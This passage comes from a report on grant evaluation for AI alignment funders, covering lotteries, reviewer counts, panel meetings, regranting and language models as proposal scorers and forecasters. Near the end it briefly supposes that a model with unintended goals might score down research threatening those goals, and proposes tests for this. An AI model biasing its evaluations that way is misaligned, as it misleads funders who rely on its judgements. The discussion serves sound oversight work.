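|---|---|---|
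| Winners do the project 70% of the time, losers 30% | – | 20–25 |
| A large difference in the quality of results | 0.5 | 63 |
| A small difference in the quality of results | 0.2 | about 390 |
| What a narrow draw gives up, when r is 0.3 | 0.04 | over 8,000 |

In the example with 30 and 24 successes, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20. A fund would need several rounds to distinguish this from no effect, but it could detect the larger difference, between 30 and 4 successes, in one round.

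Testing whether a draw chooses better or worse projects than a panel is much harder, because both groups consist of funded projects and the difference between them is small. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 780 grants in total, or twice that if the measure of results had a reliability of 0.5. The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants in its busy year to March 2023 and little more than 820 in its whole existence.

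Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked through a trial of this kind for a large British health programme. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would need 132 funded projects in each group. If 20% of applications were funded, that would require 1,320 applications. At 180 suitable applications a year, awarding the grants alone would take 7.3 years, and the results for patients would arrive no earlier than year 17. Stafford and colleagues recommend that funders pool their applications or choose outcomes that appear sooner.

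They also suggest *shadow experiments* for questions that don't depend on how the research turns out. A fund makes its decisions as usual, then simulates thousands of lottery draws from the same applications. This would show, for example, whether a lottery would have supported more newcomers. It costs almost nothing, but it can't show how the projects the fund rejected would have turned out.

For a partial lottery to serve as a real trial, the fund has to follow up losers as carefully as winners and accept whatever the draw produces. Leeds planned to redraw if the result favoured a privileged group, which is understandable but would spoil an experiment. Letting losers enter the next round, as in New Zealand, also makes the groups harder to compare, because many losers eventually win. Money from other funders narrows the gap between winners and losers too, but that isn't a flaw in the trial,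 because the fund's own grants really did make less difference.

### Would a lottery suit alignment funders?

No alignment funder seems to have tried a partial lottery, at least in public. One reason may be that lotteries are a way to ration money, and large alignment funders say they have a greater shortage of staff than of money. A fund that can afford every proposal it expects to be above its bar should fund them all rather than choose among them by lot.

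An alignment fund would also have to screen out projects that might do harm before the draw. A threshold based only on competence would let them in. New Zealand's panels judge whether an idea is potentially transformative and viable, and a dangerous project could easily be both. Checking for harm would take some of the time that a lottery is supposed to save.

Open calls with many applicants are the most natural place to try a partial lottery. The Alignment Project chose 60 winners from more than 800 applications, after staff had cut the list to 101. It could have accepted the best 40 of the 101, rejected the weakest 21 and drawn 20 winners from the other 40. By the selection formula, the draw would have lost about 13% of the value that its reviewers' ranking of the 101 could add. It would also have provided 20 winners and 20 losers to compare, which is roughly enough to learn whether marginal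 projects need the grants to go ahead, but far too few to learn whether the grants improve the research.

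## Changes to human review

A partial lottery doesn't change how accurate reviewers are. A fund can also try to make them more accurate by adding reviewers, changing how they confer or changing what they judge. Researchers have tested several of these changes at science funders. Nearly all the tests measured whether reviewers agreed or which proposals won, not whether the research turned out better.

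### More reviewers

The table shows what each extra reviewer adds, assuming that a single reviewer's ICC is 0.3 and that the average of three reviewers has an r of 0.3. An ICC of 0.3 is the middle of the range that seems likely for alignment. The value that review adds over choosing at random is proportional to r, and the last column gives the increase in that value.

| Reviewers per proposal | r | Gain over one reviewer fewer |
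|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | – |
| 2 | 0.27 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 1% |

Sorrell, Mcardle and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of external peer reviewer scores for funding applications*, studied 1,561 reviews of 280 applications to Britain's National Institute for Health Research. The reviewers' average score predicted the funding board's decision better than a single reviewer's score, with an area under the curve of 0.75 against 0.62 (0.5 is chance). Sorrell and colleagues found no substantial improvement beyond four reviewers and suggested that funders could save effort by stopping there.

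But the scores were predicting the board's decisions, not research results. The board had seen the scores before it decided, so the study partly measures how much the board trusted its reviewers. The study was also too small to detect gains like those in the table. Only 38 applications with a clear decision had four reviewers, and the area under the curve for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.91.

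*Menage a Quoi?* (Snell 2015) settled on five reviewers per application. Canada's national health research funder had collected nine independent scores for each of 100 fellowship applications, and Snell drew from these scores 10,000 times to simulate competitions with 1 to 21 reviewers. Up to about five, each extra reviewer made decisions noticeably more consistent. Snell measured consistency by how rarely one more reviewer would change the outcome. This has to improve as reviewers are added, because a tenth score moves an average less than a third score does, so it doesn't measure whether the decisions were right. Snell also cites an estimate, based on a strict standard of precision, of 38,416 reviews per application.

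Comparing the gain from an extra review with the time it takes is more useful. The systematic review *Peer review of health research funding proposals* reports that reviewers in an Australian trial of simplified review spent 3.6 to 3.9 hours on each proposal. At 3.75 hours each, giving 100 proposals a fourth review takes 375 hours. If the fund accepts 30 of the proposals and the standard deviation of their values is $50,000, measured in dollars at the bar, the extra reviews are worth about $31,000, or $83 an hour.

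Snell found that luck mattered most for applications in the middle of the ranking, so a fund can focus extra reviews there. In the same example, a fourth review for only the 24 proposals nearest the bar would produce about 85% of the gain for 90 hours' work, a return of nearly $300 an hour. That would justify paying outside reviewers, but not using a grantmaker whose time is worth $570 an hour, unless the grants were larger.

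### Discussion

Most science funders also bring reviewers together to talk. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, analysed the experiment that recreated NIH review with 25 cancer research applications. They divided 42 experienced reviewers into four panels, filmed the meetings, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

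Among the reviewers assigned to an application, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.55 after it, and was 0.67 once the rest of the panel had scored too. But agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. One application started with average scores of 2.0, 2.7, 3.3 and 3.7 in the four panels, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. After discussion, the first panel gave it 2.0 and the third gave it 5.0. The fourth didn't discuss it because its initial score was in that panel's bottom half.

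The films suggest that this happens because each panel works out its own idea of what the scores mean. In one meeting, all three assigned reviewers announced a final score of 4 for an application. The chair said this was very generous given the concerns they had raised, and all three changed to 5, a worse score. Another panel gave the same application a 3.

Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, so the fall in agreement between panels is uncertain. A larger Finnish experiment found that discussion neither reduced nor improved agreement. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which scored the same 65 proposals. Wang reports that the two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. According to Herbert (2015), the panels reached different funding decisions on 31% to 35% of the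 proposals. Herbert also cites two older comparisons with disagreement of 24% to 30%.

A fund therefore shouldn't treat agreement after a meeting as evidence of reliability.

Discussion also changes few decisions. *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2015) compared scores before and after panel meetings. According to Wang's summary, about one application in ten crossed a likely funding line, more often downwards than upwards. Longer discussions had little more effect than short ones. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) surveyed reviewers and found that they tend to think well of these meetings. Nobody seems to have checked whether the changed decisions were better.

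Bieri, Roser and colleagues (2021), in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, compared funding decisions with and without panel meetings at the Swiss National Science Foundation. Two panel members scored each of 134 applications. The foundation decided the clear cases on those scores, and panels met to discuss the other 67. Using the two scores alone would have given the same outcome for 87% of applications. Part of that agreement was automatic, because half the applications never went to a meeting. Among those that did, the agreement was 73%, compared with about 50% expected from random choice.

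Dropping the meetings would have saved about $91,000 over two rounds, or 55% of the cost of evaluation, and applicants would have heard back at least a month sooner. The 31 hours of meetings, with about 19 members on each panel, took roughly 600 hours of reviewers' time, enough for 160 more reviews at 3.75 hours each.

Meetings are still useful when one person knows something the others don't. Suppose one of four reviewers knows that a proposed method failed last year. That reviewer's low score won't lower the average much, but the other three might change their minds if they heard the reason for it. A fund can get most of this benefit by collecting independent scores first, then asking reviewers to exchange facts about the proposals near the funding cutoff and score them again. It should do the same for any project that might do harm, whatever its first scores.

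### Feedback and training

*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* describes a randomised trial in which 42 reviewers at the Norwegian Foundation Dam received one of two kinds of feedback. One group got a one-page summary of the whole committee's scores. Reviewers in the other group each got two personal reports comparing their scores with the committee's, including one while they could still change their scores.

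Personal feedback made no clear difference to how closely reviewers agreed on the quality of proposals. Two reviewers of the same proposal differed by about 2 points on average on a 10-point scale, and this gap shrank by 0.17 points more in the group that received personal reports (95% CI −0.05 to 0.42). The trial can't rule out a worthwhile effect, especially since both groups received some feedback. If the 0.17-point effect were real and came entirely from smaller errors, review would add about 3% more value for a fund that averages three reviewers' scores with an ICC of 0.3.

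A large gain would be surprising, because the broader Norwegian data suggest that reviewers' habitual harshness explains little of the disagreement. But the reports came from a spreadsheet template, so repeating them would take almost no effort.

The same paper describes a more impressive result from Sattler and colleagues, whose reviewers matched descriptions to the points on a rating scale that the descriptions were written to fit. They didn't judge proposals. The ICC was 0.89 among reviewers who watched an 11-minute training video and 0.61 among those who received only written information. The video taught reviewers to use the scale, which is a much easier skill than telling which research will succeed.

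### Specialists and written criteria

Choosing reviewers who know the subject would probably help, but there is little evidence on how much. Specialists tend to score proposals in their own field more harshly. Gallo and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Boudreau and colleagues that found the same pattern when reviewers didn't know who the applicants were, so personal rivalry is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Boudreau's team thought that specialists notice more flaws. That would make their scores more informative, but neither study followed the projects to check.

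When reviewers do know who is applying, closeness can help applicants instead. Gallo and colleagues cite an NIH study in which applicants did better when panel members had cited their work. The panel members may have known more about these applicants, or they may have favoured familiar names. In a small field like alignment, these two explanations will be hard to tell apart. One precaution is to have the same specialist read and rank all the competing proposals on a topic, so that the specialist's severity doesn't count against only one of them.

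Written criteria should help by making reviewers judge the same things. NIH reviewers score significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment, then give an overall score. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* explains that the overall score isn't a sum of the other five. The Foundation Dam used 13 criteria, yet the average of three reviewers had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of only 0.33 in 2017 and 0.43 in 2018. Using many criteria doesn't guarantee agreement, though reviewers might have agreed even less without them.

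Some people think AI safety funders neglect such practices. One critic spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges gave points for specific achievements, such as up to eight for providing as many apartments as promised. The critic argues that without written criteria, AI safety grantmakers can't tell whether they are backing the best projects or just the ones they like. The critic also looked up the staff of five large AI safety funders and found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a traditional philanthropy. (The critic had led an AI policy group that depended on donors in the field, and so had a stake in the question.)

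Mainstream funders review grants more formally. *Decision-making approaches used by UK and international health funding organisations* surveyed 29 research programmes, of which 97% used external reviewers and 86% held committee meetings. In an older survey, *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review*, 22 of 27 funders gave external reviewers written guidelines.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that very few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers. Many will do it for ten hours a week, but assessing a part-timer's judgement takes a fund just as long as assessing a full-timer's, and part-timers do perhaps a quarter of the work and tend to leave sooner. High salaries are also awkward for charities, which worry about appearing to enrich insiders. The critic suggested hiring experienced grantmakers from other fields to check budgets and management, and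 using part-time advisers for the technical questions.

The reply explains well why funds are short of staff, but not why they lack written criteria, which a fund can draft without hiring anyone. Funds can also find outside reviewers for alignment research, as the Alignment Project did, and it published the criteria its staff used. Deciding what to give points for is harder. Apartments are easy to count, but points for papers or citations might reward alignment work that makes no difference. The critic accepts that grantmakers should overrule the points when they can explain why in writing.

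### The S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines judgements differently, through its S-Process. The "S" stands for "simulation", because the fund's evaluators, called recommenders, and its donors can see how the money would be divided under different assumptions about whom to trust. The 2024 round had three tracks, and its recommenders included the writers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

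Each recommender starts by drawing a curve for every application, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve includes the value of the first dollar and the most money the organisation could use. A program then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving a slice of money to the application that has the highest value on that recommender's curves at that point. The recommenders see the result, vote on which applications to discuss, and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. The donors also set curves, which show how much they value letting each recommender direct more of the money.

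Suppose two recommenders, Dev and Eva, have $200,000 to divide in slices of $50,000. The table shows how much good they think each dollar would do.

| Project | Dev: first $50,000 | Dev: second $50,000 | Eva: first $50,000 | Eva: second $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 |

Dev's first slice goes to A and Eva's goes to C. On Dev's second turn, Dev values more money for A at only 5, so B gets the slice. Eva's second slice goes to C again. A and B each receive $50,000, and C, which Dev thinks is worthless, receives $100,000. If the fund had averaged the two recommenders' values, A would have received $100,000 and C only $50,000.

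This is deliberate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the design favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. The closest evidence is against this choice, since Wang found that average scores picked better papers than one reviewer's enthusiasm did. The design is also risky when a project might do harm. If Dev thought C was worth −20 instead of zero, the turns would come out the same, unless discussion changed Eva's mind or a donor stepped in. The panel that the fund set up in 2026 to advise on disputed grants is a partial remedy.

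The curves themselves seem more clearly useful. An ordinary score doesn't show whether a project needs only $50,000 or could use $5 million equally well. A fund could average its evaluators' curves, which would keep this advantage while giving less weight to a single enthusiast. No one seems to have compared the two versions.

### One person with a budget

In *regranting*, a funder gives individuals their own budgets and lets them make grants without a committee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this for urgent requests through "Speculation Grants", and later adjusts each person's budget through what it calls impact futures. If these adjustments reflect actual results, people who choose grants well will control more of the money over time, though in alignment that feedback could take years.

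Regranting is fast, but only one person judges each proposal. With an ICC of 0.3, review adds 27% less value with one reviewer than with three. To make up for this, a regranter would have to be 37% more accurate than an ordinary single reviewer. That is plausible if the regranter has worked with the applicant, but less so if the applicant is a stranger. A group of independent regranters is also more likely to fund a harmful project, because only one of them has to misjudge it.

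The best evidence on individual discretion comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency for energy research, where programme directors choose projects after seeing outside reviews. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), cited by Wang, found that the directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, with no significant loss in short-term performance. The directors had several expert opinions to draw on, so the result supports giving one person the final decision more than letting one person do the whole evaluation.

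### Judging the project and the person separately

An ordinary application requires the same person to have a good idea and be able to carry it out. If 20% of applicants have a good idea, 20% could run a project well, and the two are unrelated, only 4% offer both. A fund that judges ideas and people separately can match one applicant's good idea with someone else who could lead the project well.

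The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, runs the Launch Sequence, a call for projects to prepare the world for advanced AI. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for each idea it uses, and the author doesn't have to run the project. The institute develops the plan, introduces it to donors and helps recruit a leader. Atlas Computing, a non-profit, is instead hiring full-time staff to find neglected problems and turn them into plans for others to take on.

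Judging each plan once also saves work, as Kim argued. If judging a plan takes eight hours and judging a person takes two, ten separate proposals take 100 hours, but ten applicants for one plan take 28. The comparison is also fairer, because reviewers who see a plan and its author together tend to let one impression influence all their judgements. Judging plans separately should work best for tools, datasets and new organisations. In exploratory research, the plan changes every few weeks, so the person's judgement is a large part of what the fund is paying for. Neither organisation seems to have published results showing whether its projects do better.

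### Gain per hour

The next table ranks the changes for which a rough calculation is possible, using a fund that has 100 applications for $50,000 each, accepts 30 and already averages three reviewers. It assumes that the feedback reports take ten hours to prepare and read, and that a panel of ten spends 15 minutes on each of the best 50 applications.

| Change | Extra hours | Gain in the value that review adds |
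|---|---|---|
| Personal feedback on scoring | 10 | About 3% if the Norwegian estimate is right, perhaps nothing |
| Fourth review for the 24 proposals nearest the bar | 90 | 5% |
| Fourth review for every proposal | 375 | 6% |
| Panel discussion of the top half | 125 | None shown |

A fund that already holds such meetings could probably gain most by cutting them back and spending the time on extra reviews of proposals near the funding bar. Regranting, which uses one reviewer instead of three, would save 750 hours but lose 27% of the value that review adds. That is a poor trade unless the fund is very short of time or the regranters are unusually well informed.

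Judging plans separately could do better than everything in the table when many people are able to run the same plan, but that is a guess from the arithmetic. Written criteria are also untested in alignment, but even a small improvement would justify the effort. If two days of drafting raised the value that review adds by 1%, the return would be about $325 an hour, slightly more than from extra reviews near the bar.

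## AI systems as evaluators of proposals

Reviewing a science proposal can take a person nearly four hours. A language model can read the same proposal in minutes, for a few dollars or less, so it could be worth using even if its judgments are worse than a person's. A fund might use one to score proposals, to forecast whether a stated event will happen, or to gather facts for a grantmaker who then decides.

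An AI system's scores, forecasts and factual findings each need a different test. Scores are useful if they correlate with the value of the research that follows. Forecasts should be calibrated and should give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't; the Brier score combines these two qualities. Factual findings must be accurate and must include anything that would change the decision, such as evidence that a neighbouring field already uses a method the applicant presents as new. Nearly all the published tests in grant review concern scores, and they compare models with human reviewers rather than with research results.

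### Scores compared with reviewers' scores

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. These applications are well known because Wennerås and Wold found in 1997 that women had to be much more productive than men to get the same scores from reviewers. Perfect agreement with those reviewers therefore wouldn't prove that a model judges well.

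The study appeared in March 2026 and used six models that anyone can download: Gemma 3 27B, Magistral Small, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 32B and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. Each model scored each application five times. For a typical model, the correlation between its average score and the reviewers' average was 0.22. The highest correlation was 0.33, for Gemma when it was given only titles and summaries. Giving the models the full text did not clearly improve the correlation, which suggests that the scores were guesses based on topic and style.

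Disagreement among the reviewers limits how high these correlations could go. Two panels scored 26 of the applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62. The square root of that, 0.79, is the highest correlation any model could have with one panel's scores. Dividing the models' correlations by 0.79 gives a correlation with the panels' common view of 0.28 for the typical model and 0.42 for Gemma. This correction is rough, since with 26 applications the panels' true correlation could be from 0.32 to 0.81.

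In September, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, using 2,267 applications to two British research councils from 2023. Gemma 3 27B again did best. Its average score over ten runs had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average. Its correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. By this measure Gemma was about three quarters as good as a human reviewer, although it was given only two sections of each application.

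As a rough estimate from these figures, if a fund already averages three such reviewers, adding Gemma's score with the best weighting would bring the result about 4% closer to the reviewers' common view. A fourth reviewer would bring it 7% closer. Gemma's 4% is a good gain for a few minutes of computing, but it improves the choice of research only if Gemma and the reviewers make different mistakes.

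Gemma did much worse at matching the scores of final panel members. Its scores had a correlation of 0.14 with a member's, compared with 0.38 between two members. But panel members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably made them agree more with each other.

Both studies used medium-sized models that can run offline, because proposals are confidential. The studies' results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

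### Forecasting which research will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (June 2025), Wen, Si and colleagues compared models' predictions with experimental results rather than reviewers' opinions. They gave models pairs of ideas from AI papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search older papers picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

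Without that training, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3 were right about half the time. (The test marked an answer wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places, so a model that guessed afresh each time would have scored only 25%. The untrained models may have known a little.)

The team also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs on language models, including some on alignment. A majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained model on 29 (64.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. On unpublished projects, which the model can't have seen in its training data, it was right 63.6% of the time.

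If results follow a bell curve, picking the better of two random ideas 64% of the time implies a correlation of about 0.43 between predictions and results. That is well above the 0.1 to 0.3 that seems likely for alignment reviewers, but a fund shouldn't expect to match it. The two ideas in each pair shared a measurable goal, whereas proposals to a fund usually have different goals, and the hard part is judging which goal matters. Alignment also lacks thousands of past projects with agreed results to train on. The method is better suited to narrower choices, such as which of two techniques for detecting deception to fund first.

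A May 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, describes training cheaper models to make such predictions and explain them. The explanations would let a grantmaker check the reasoning.

Models did less well in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (April 2026) tested them on 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models got 14% to 26% of the questions right, and human experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. A fund deciding which proposals to investigate further needs to know which first impressions are reliable, and these models'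 confidence didn't indicate that.

### Trials by public funders

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain was an early user of automated screening, which Carbonell Cortés, Rondelli and López-Verdeguer describe as a way to catch immature proposals before peer review. According to Sandström and Thelwall, two human experts briefly check the proposals the screening models score lowest, and the foundation rejects a proposal early only if both agree it is weak. This has slightly reduced the number of full reviews.

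CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network, went much further by using AI to reject half the proposals in a funding call before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (September 2026). After a backlash, CRANE promised to reassess every application, the magazine reported in *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

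The number of good proposals a model would reject depends heavily on the share it rejects overall. At Gemma's correlation of 0.26, a model that rejected the lower half of all proposals would reject about 35% of those that reviewers would have put in their top fifth. If it rejected only the lowest tenth, it would lose between 4% and 5% of them. CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than Gemma.

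UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which funds CRANE, is moving more slowly. In September 2026 it announced a retrospective trial that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. The trial is cheap and harms no applicant, but it measures agreement with past decisions, including the bad ones. UKRI could learn more by also checking which funded projects later did well.

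The Innovation and Research Caucus' evidence review *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (December 2025) supports using AI to pre-screen and summarise proposals, but not to peer review them or make final decisions. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested models' written reviews by altering six British engineering and physical science proposals. In Thelwall and colleagues' summary of that test, the models' reviews couldn't replace human ones but contained some useful suggestions.

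### Tools for AI safety donors

Manifund's tool Manival evaluates projects by criteria that a donor chooses, such as the leaders' expertise. In the first version, a search model, Perplexity's Sonar, looked up each criterion online and gave it a score with reasons, and Anthropic's Claude Opus combined these into an overall evaluation. Manival can also imitate how a particular grantmaker might judge a project. Its makers expected it to be useful mainly for flagging projects that deserve a closer look. One early user found that it had marked an applicant down for giving no information about the team's background, although the application contained plenty.

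Grantmaking.ai is mainly a shared source of facts. Brooks described it in April 2026 as a public database of people and projects seeking money, where experienced reviewers publish and explain their top picks. Once the data are in one place, the plan is for AI to sort applications and keep profiles up to date.

*Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* is a 2026 case study by FutureSearch, a company that sells its AI forecaster. The company forecast an outcome for each of 18 open proposals, most of them on AI safety, at three levels of funding: none, part of the request and all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. The system ran an average of 78 searches per proposal.

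Each question is whether an outside body will make serious use of the project's new work by the end of 2028. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, the question is whether two leading AI companies or government safety institutes will document using its tools in official evaluations. The forecast was 21% if the donor gives nothing and 31% with the full $1.96 million.

The difference between the two forecasts is more useful than a single forecast because it estimates what the donor's money would change, allowing for other funders who might step in. But the difference depends heavily on the chosen target. The forecasts put the chance that ControlAI, a campaign group, would reach 250 named parliamentary supporters at 39% without the donation and 70% with $1 million. ControlAI already had 120 to 130 by FutureSearch's count, so with a target of 150 the donation might have appeared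 to make hardly any difference. Like most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts, these don't estimate how much each outcome is worth.

FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, a general-purpose agent from Anthropic. Assuming no donation, the two systems' forecasts were close for Transluce (25% from Claude, 21% from FutureSearch) but further apart for ControlAI (55% and 39%) and the GPAI Policy Lab (28% and 11%), which wants to prove cryptographically how a model was trained. Claude had accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters. But it had also found that the GPAI Policy Lab's chief executive sits on an EU panel that advises on the AI Act, a point in the lab's favour that FutureSearch's system missed.

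Nobody knows yet which system was closer, because the questions about these grants won't resolve until the end of 2028. Even then, 18 outcomes will give only a rough idea of how accurate FutureSearch's forecaster is. FutureSearch reports that the forecaster beat leading general agents on thousands of other questions.

### When a review costs three dollars

FutureSearch's bill was about $3.17 per proposal. At that price, the Long-Term Future Fund could have studied all 878 applications from one busy year for about $2,800.

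Suppose an automated report would typically shift the estimated value of a $50,000 proposal by 10%, or $5,000. By the value-of-information formula, a $3.17 report is worth buying for any proposal within about $14,000 of the funding bar. If an hour of a grantmaker's time costs $570 and would shift the estimate by the same amount, that hour is worth paying for only if the proposal is within about $4,200 of the bar. A fund can therefore use automated reports to study many proposals that it would otherwise accept or reject after a brief look.

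Reading the reports costs far more than producing them. Spending ten minutes on each of 878 reports would take 146 hours, worth about $83,000 at the same rate. To keep most of the saving, a fund has to let the system select which reports a person reads, such as those that would move a proposal above or below the funding bar. The fund then depends on the system to identify the exceptions.

### Errors that models share

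Running a model a hundred times and averaging the answers is cheap, but it removes only the random differences between runs, not the mistakes that the model makes every time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (November 2026) found this pattern in small models' rough numerical estimates. Thelwall and colleagues' results fit it too, since going from five runs of Gemma to ten raised the correlation with reviewers only from 0.24 to 0.26.

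Using different models has limited benefit because their errors tend to be similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem.

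If each evaluator's errors have a correlation of c with every other evaluator's, averaging k of them leaves this share of one evaluator's error variance:

c + (1 − c) / k

The table shows how this changes r, the correlation between scores and true value, if one person and one model each start at 0.30.

| Evaluators averaged | r for people (c = 0.2) | r for models (c = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
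| 3 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.58 | 0.34 |

Three people would do better than any number of such models.

The 0.77 probably overstates the problem for grants. When an event is truly unpredictable, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction, and the figure counts this as a shared error. The figures for people also come from different questions. In the Swedish data, different models' scores correlated at only 0.34. The average of all the models' scores correlated with reviewers' scores at about 0.35, compared with 0.22 for a typical single model. A fund that wants several automated opinions should therefore use models from different developers, alongside human reviews.

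Funders that screen applications with the same model would make the same mistakes, so they may all reject an unusual project that the model misjudges.

### Applicants who write for the model

Applicants can also use language models. *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* gives a range from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Curie fellowships, and the institute thinks AI is responsible for a significant part of the rise. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) points out that tighter budgets may explain some of the pressure, because researchers have fewer grants to compete for.

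With a fixed budget and 57% more applications, a fund that used to accept 30% would accept 19%. Accurate evaluation matters more when a fund is that selective, but written proposals may be less informative, since weak applicants can now produce polished ones.

If applicants can run the same model that a fund uses to score proposals, they can revise a proposal until its score rises, without improving the project. A small rise could move a proposal far up the ranking, because models give most proposals nearly the same score. In the British data, Gemma's average scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.8 for the reviewers' scores. Rewording that added 0.3 points would move a proposal from the middle of the ranking to the top sixth.

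A fund can reduce the damage by relying on evidence that is harder to polish, such as finished work or an interview. UKRI plans to use interviews for some higher-risk awards. A fund could also rewrite every proposal in a standard form before scoring it, though this would remove tricks of style but not false claims.

### Private knowledge and conflicts of interest

Sandström and Thelwall suggest that reviewers in a community as small as Swedish medicine may have drawn on prior knowledge of the applicants that the models lacked. Alignment is a small field too. A former supervisor might say on the phone that an applicant doesn't finish projects, but would be unlikely to write that publicly. Brooks hopes to make more of grantmakers' private opinions public, but hadn't decided how grantmaking.ai would handle negative ones, which are often the most useful.

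FutureSearch didn't contact any applicants, and it warns that its system may give too little attention to red flags that barely affect the forecast. For example, a project leader's dishonesty might not make an outside organization less likely to use the work, but it should still stop the grant. A model can help by listing the claims to check and the people to ask, and a grantmaker can then contact those people.

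Using models as evaluators may also create conflicts of interest. Thelwall and colleagues warn that the companies behind commercial models could influence which research gets funded on politically sensitive topics. The risk is more direct in alignment, where a proposal may aim to expose flaws in the model scoring it or to support rules that the model's developer opposes. Alignment researchers also worry that models could acquire goals nobody intended, and a model with such goals might give low scores to research that threatened those goals.

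Nobody seems to have tested for this bias in grant review. In the nearest test, Wen and colleagues added the names of famous AI labs to the losing ideas and found that their system's accuracy held up. That tested for bias toward prestige rather than self-interest. A fund could run a closer test by changing which company's model a proposal would study and checking whether the score changes. It could also have people read a random sample of the proposals that the model scores lowest, which would catch ordinary mistakes as well.

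## An estimate for alignment funds

No alignment funder seems to have published an estimate of what better evaluation would be worth to it. Open Philanthropy did a related exercise in early 2023, when it had to raise its funding bar for work on long-term risks, including AI. Staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one, then chose a cut-off that gave a sustainable rate of spending. Between 40% and 70% of the organisation's own grants, by dollars, would have met the new bar. Holden Karnofsky, who announced the new bar, thought the ideal method was to estimate the value per dollar of every grant, but he had seen several attempts at this, and none had produced recommendations he trusted more than informal judgement.

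### An upper bound from US science

The closest published estimate covers American universities. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey that asked professors at about 150 institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding. Someone who would give up much more probably expects to achieve more with the money. The team used these answers to infer how productive each professor expected to be, after allowing for differences in tastes and fields.

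They then calculated the best way to divide the existing money and duties within each of five broad fields, letting professors change their working hours in response. Research output rose by 130% to 160%. To achieve the same rise without reallocating anything, total research funding would have to grow by about 40%, or $14 billion a year. (The 40% is so much lower partly because professors with guaranteed money spend less time raising funds. Without that response, funding would have to grow by 85%.)

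Bertolotti and colleagues call these figures plausible upper bounds. They come from hypothetical questions and professors' opinions of themselves, although professors who expected to be more productive tended to have published more. The calculation also assumes the planner knows those opinions perfectly, which no reviewer does. A funder couldn't closely approximate the planner's allocation by reading CVs, because rank, age, gender and past output explained little of who had too much or too little money.

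### How much alignment grants differ

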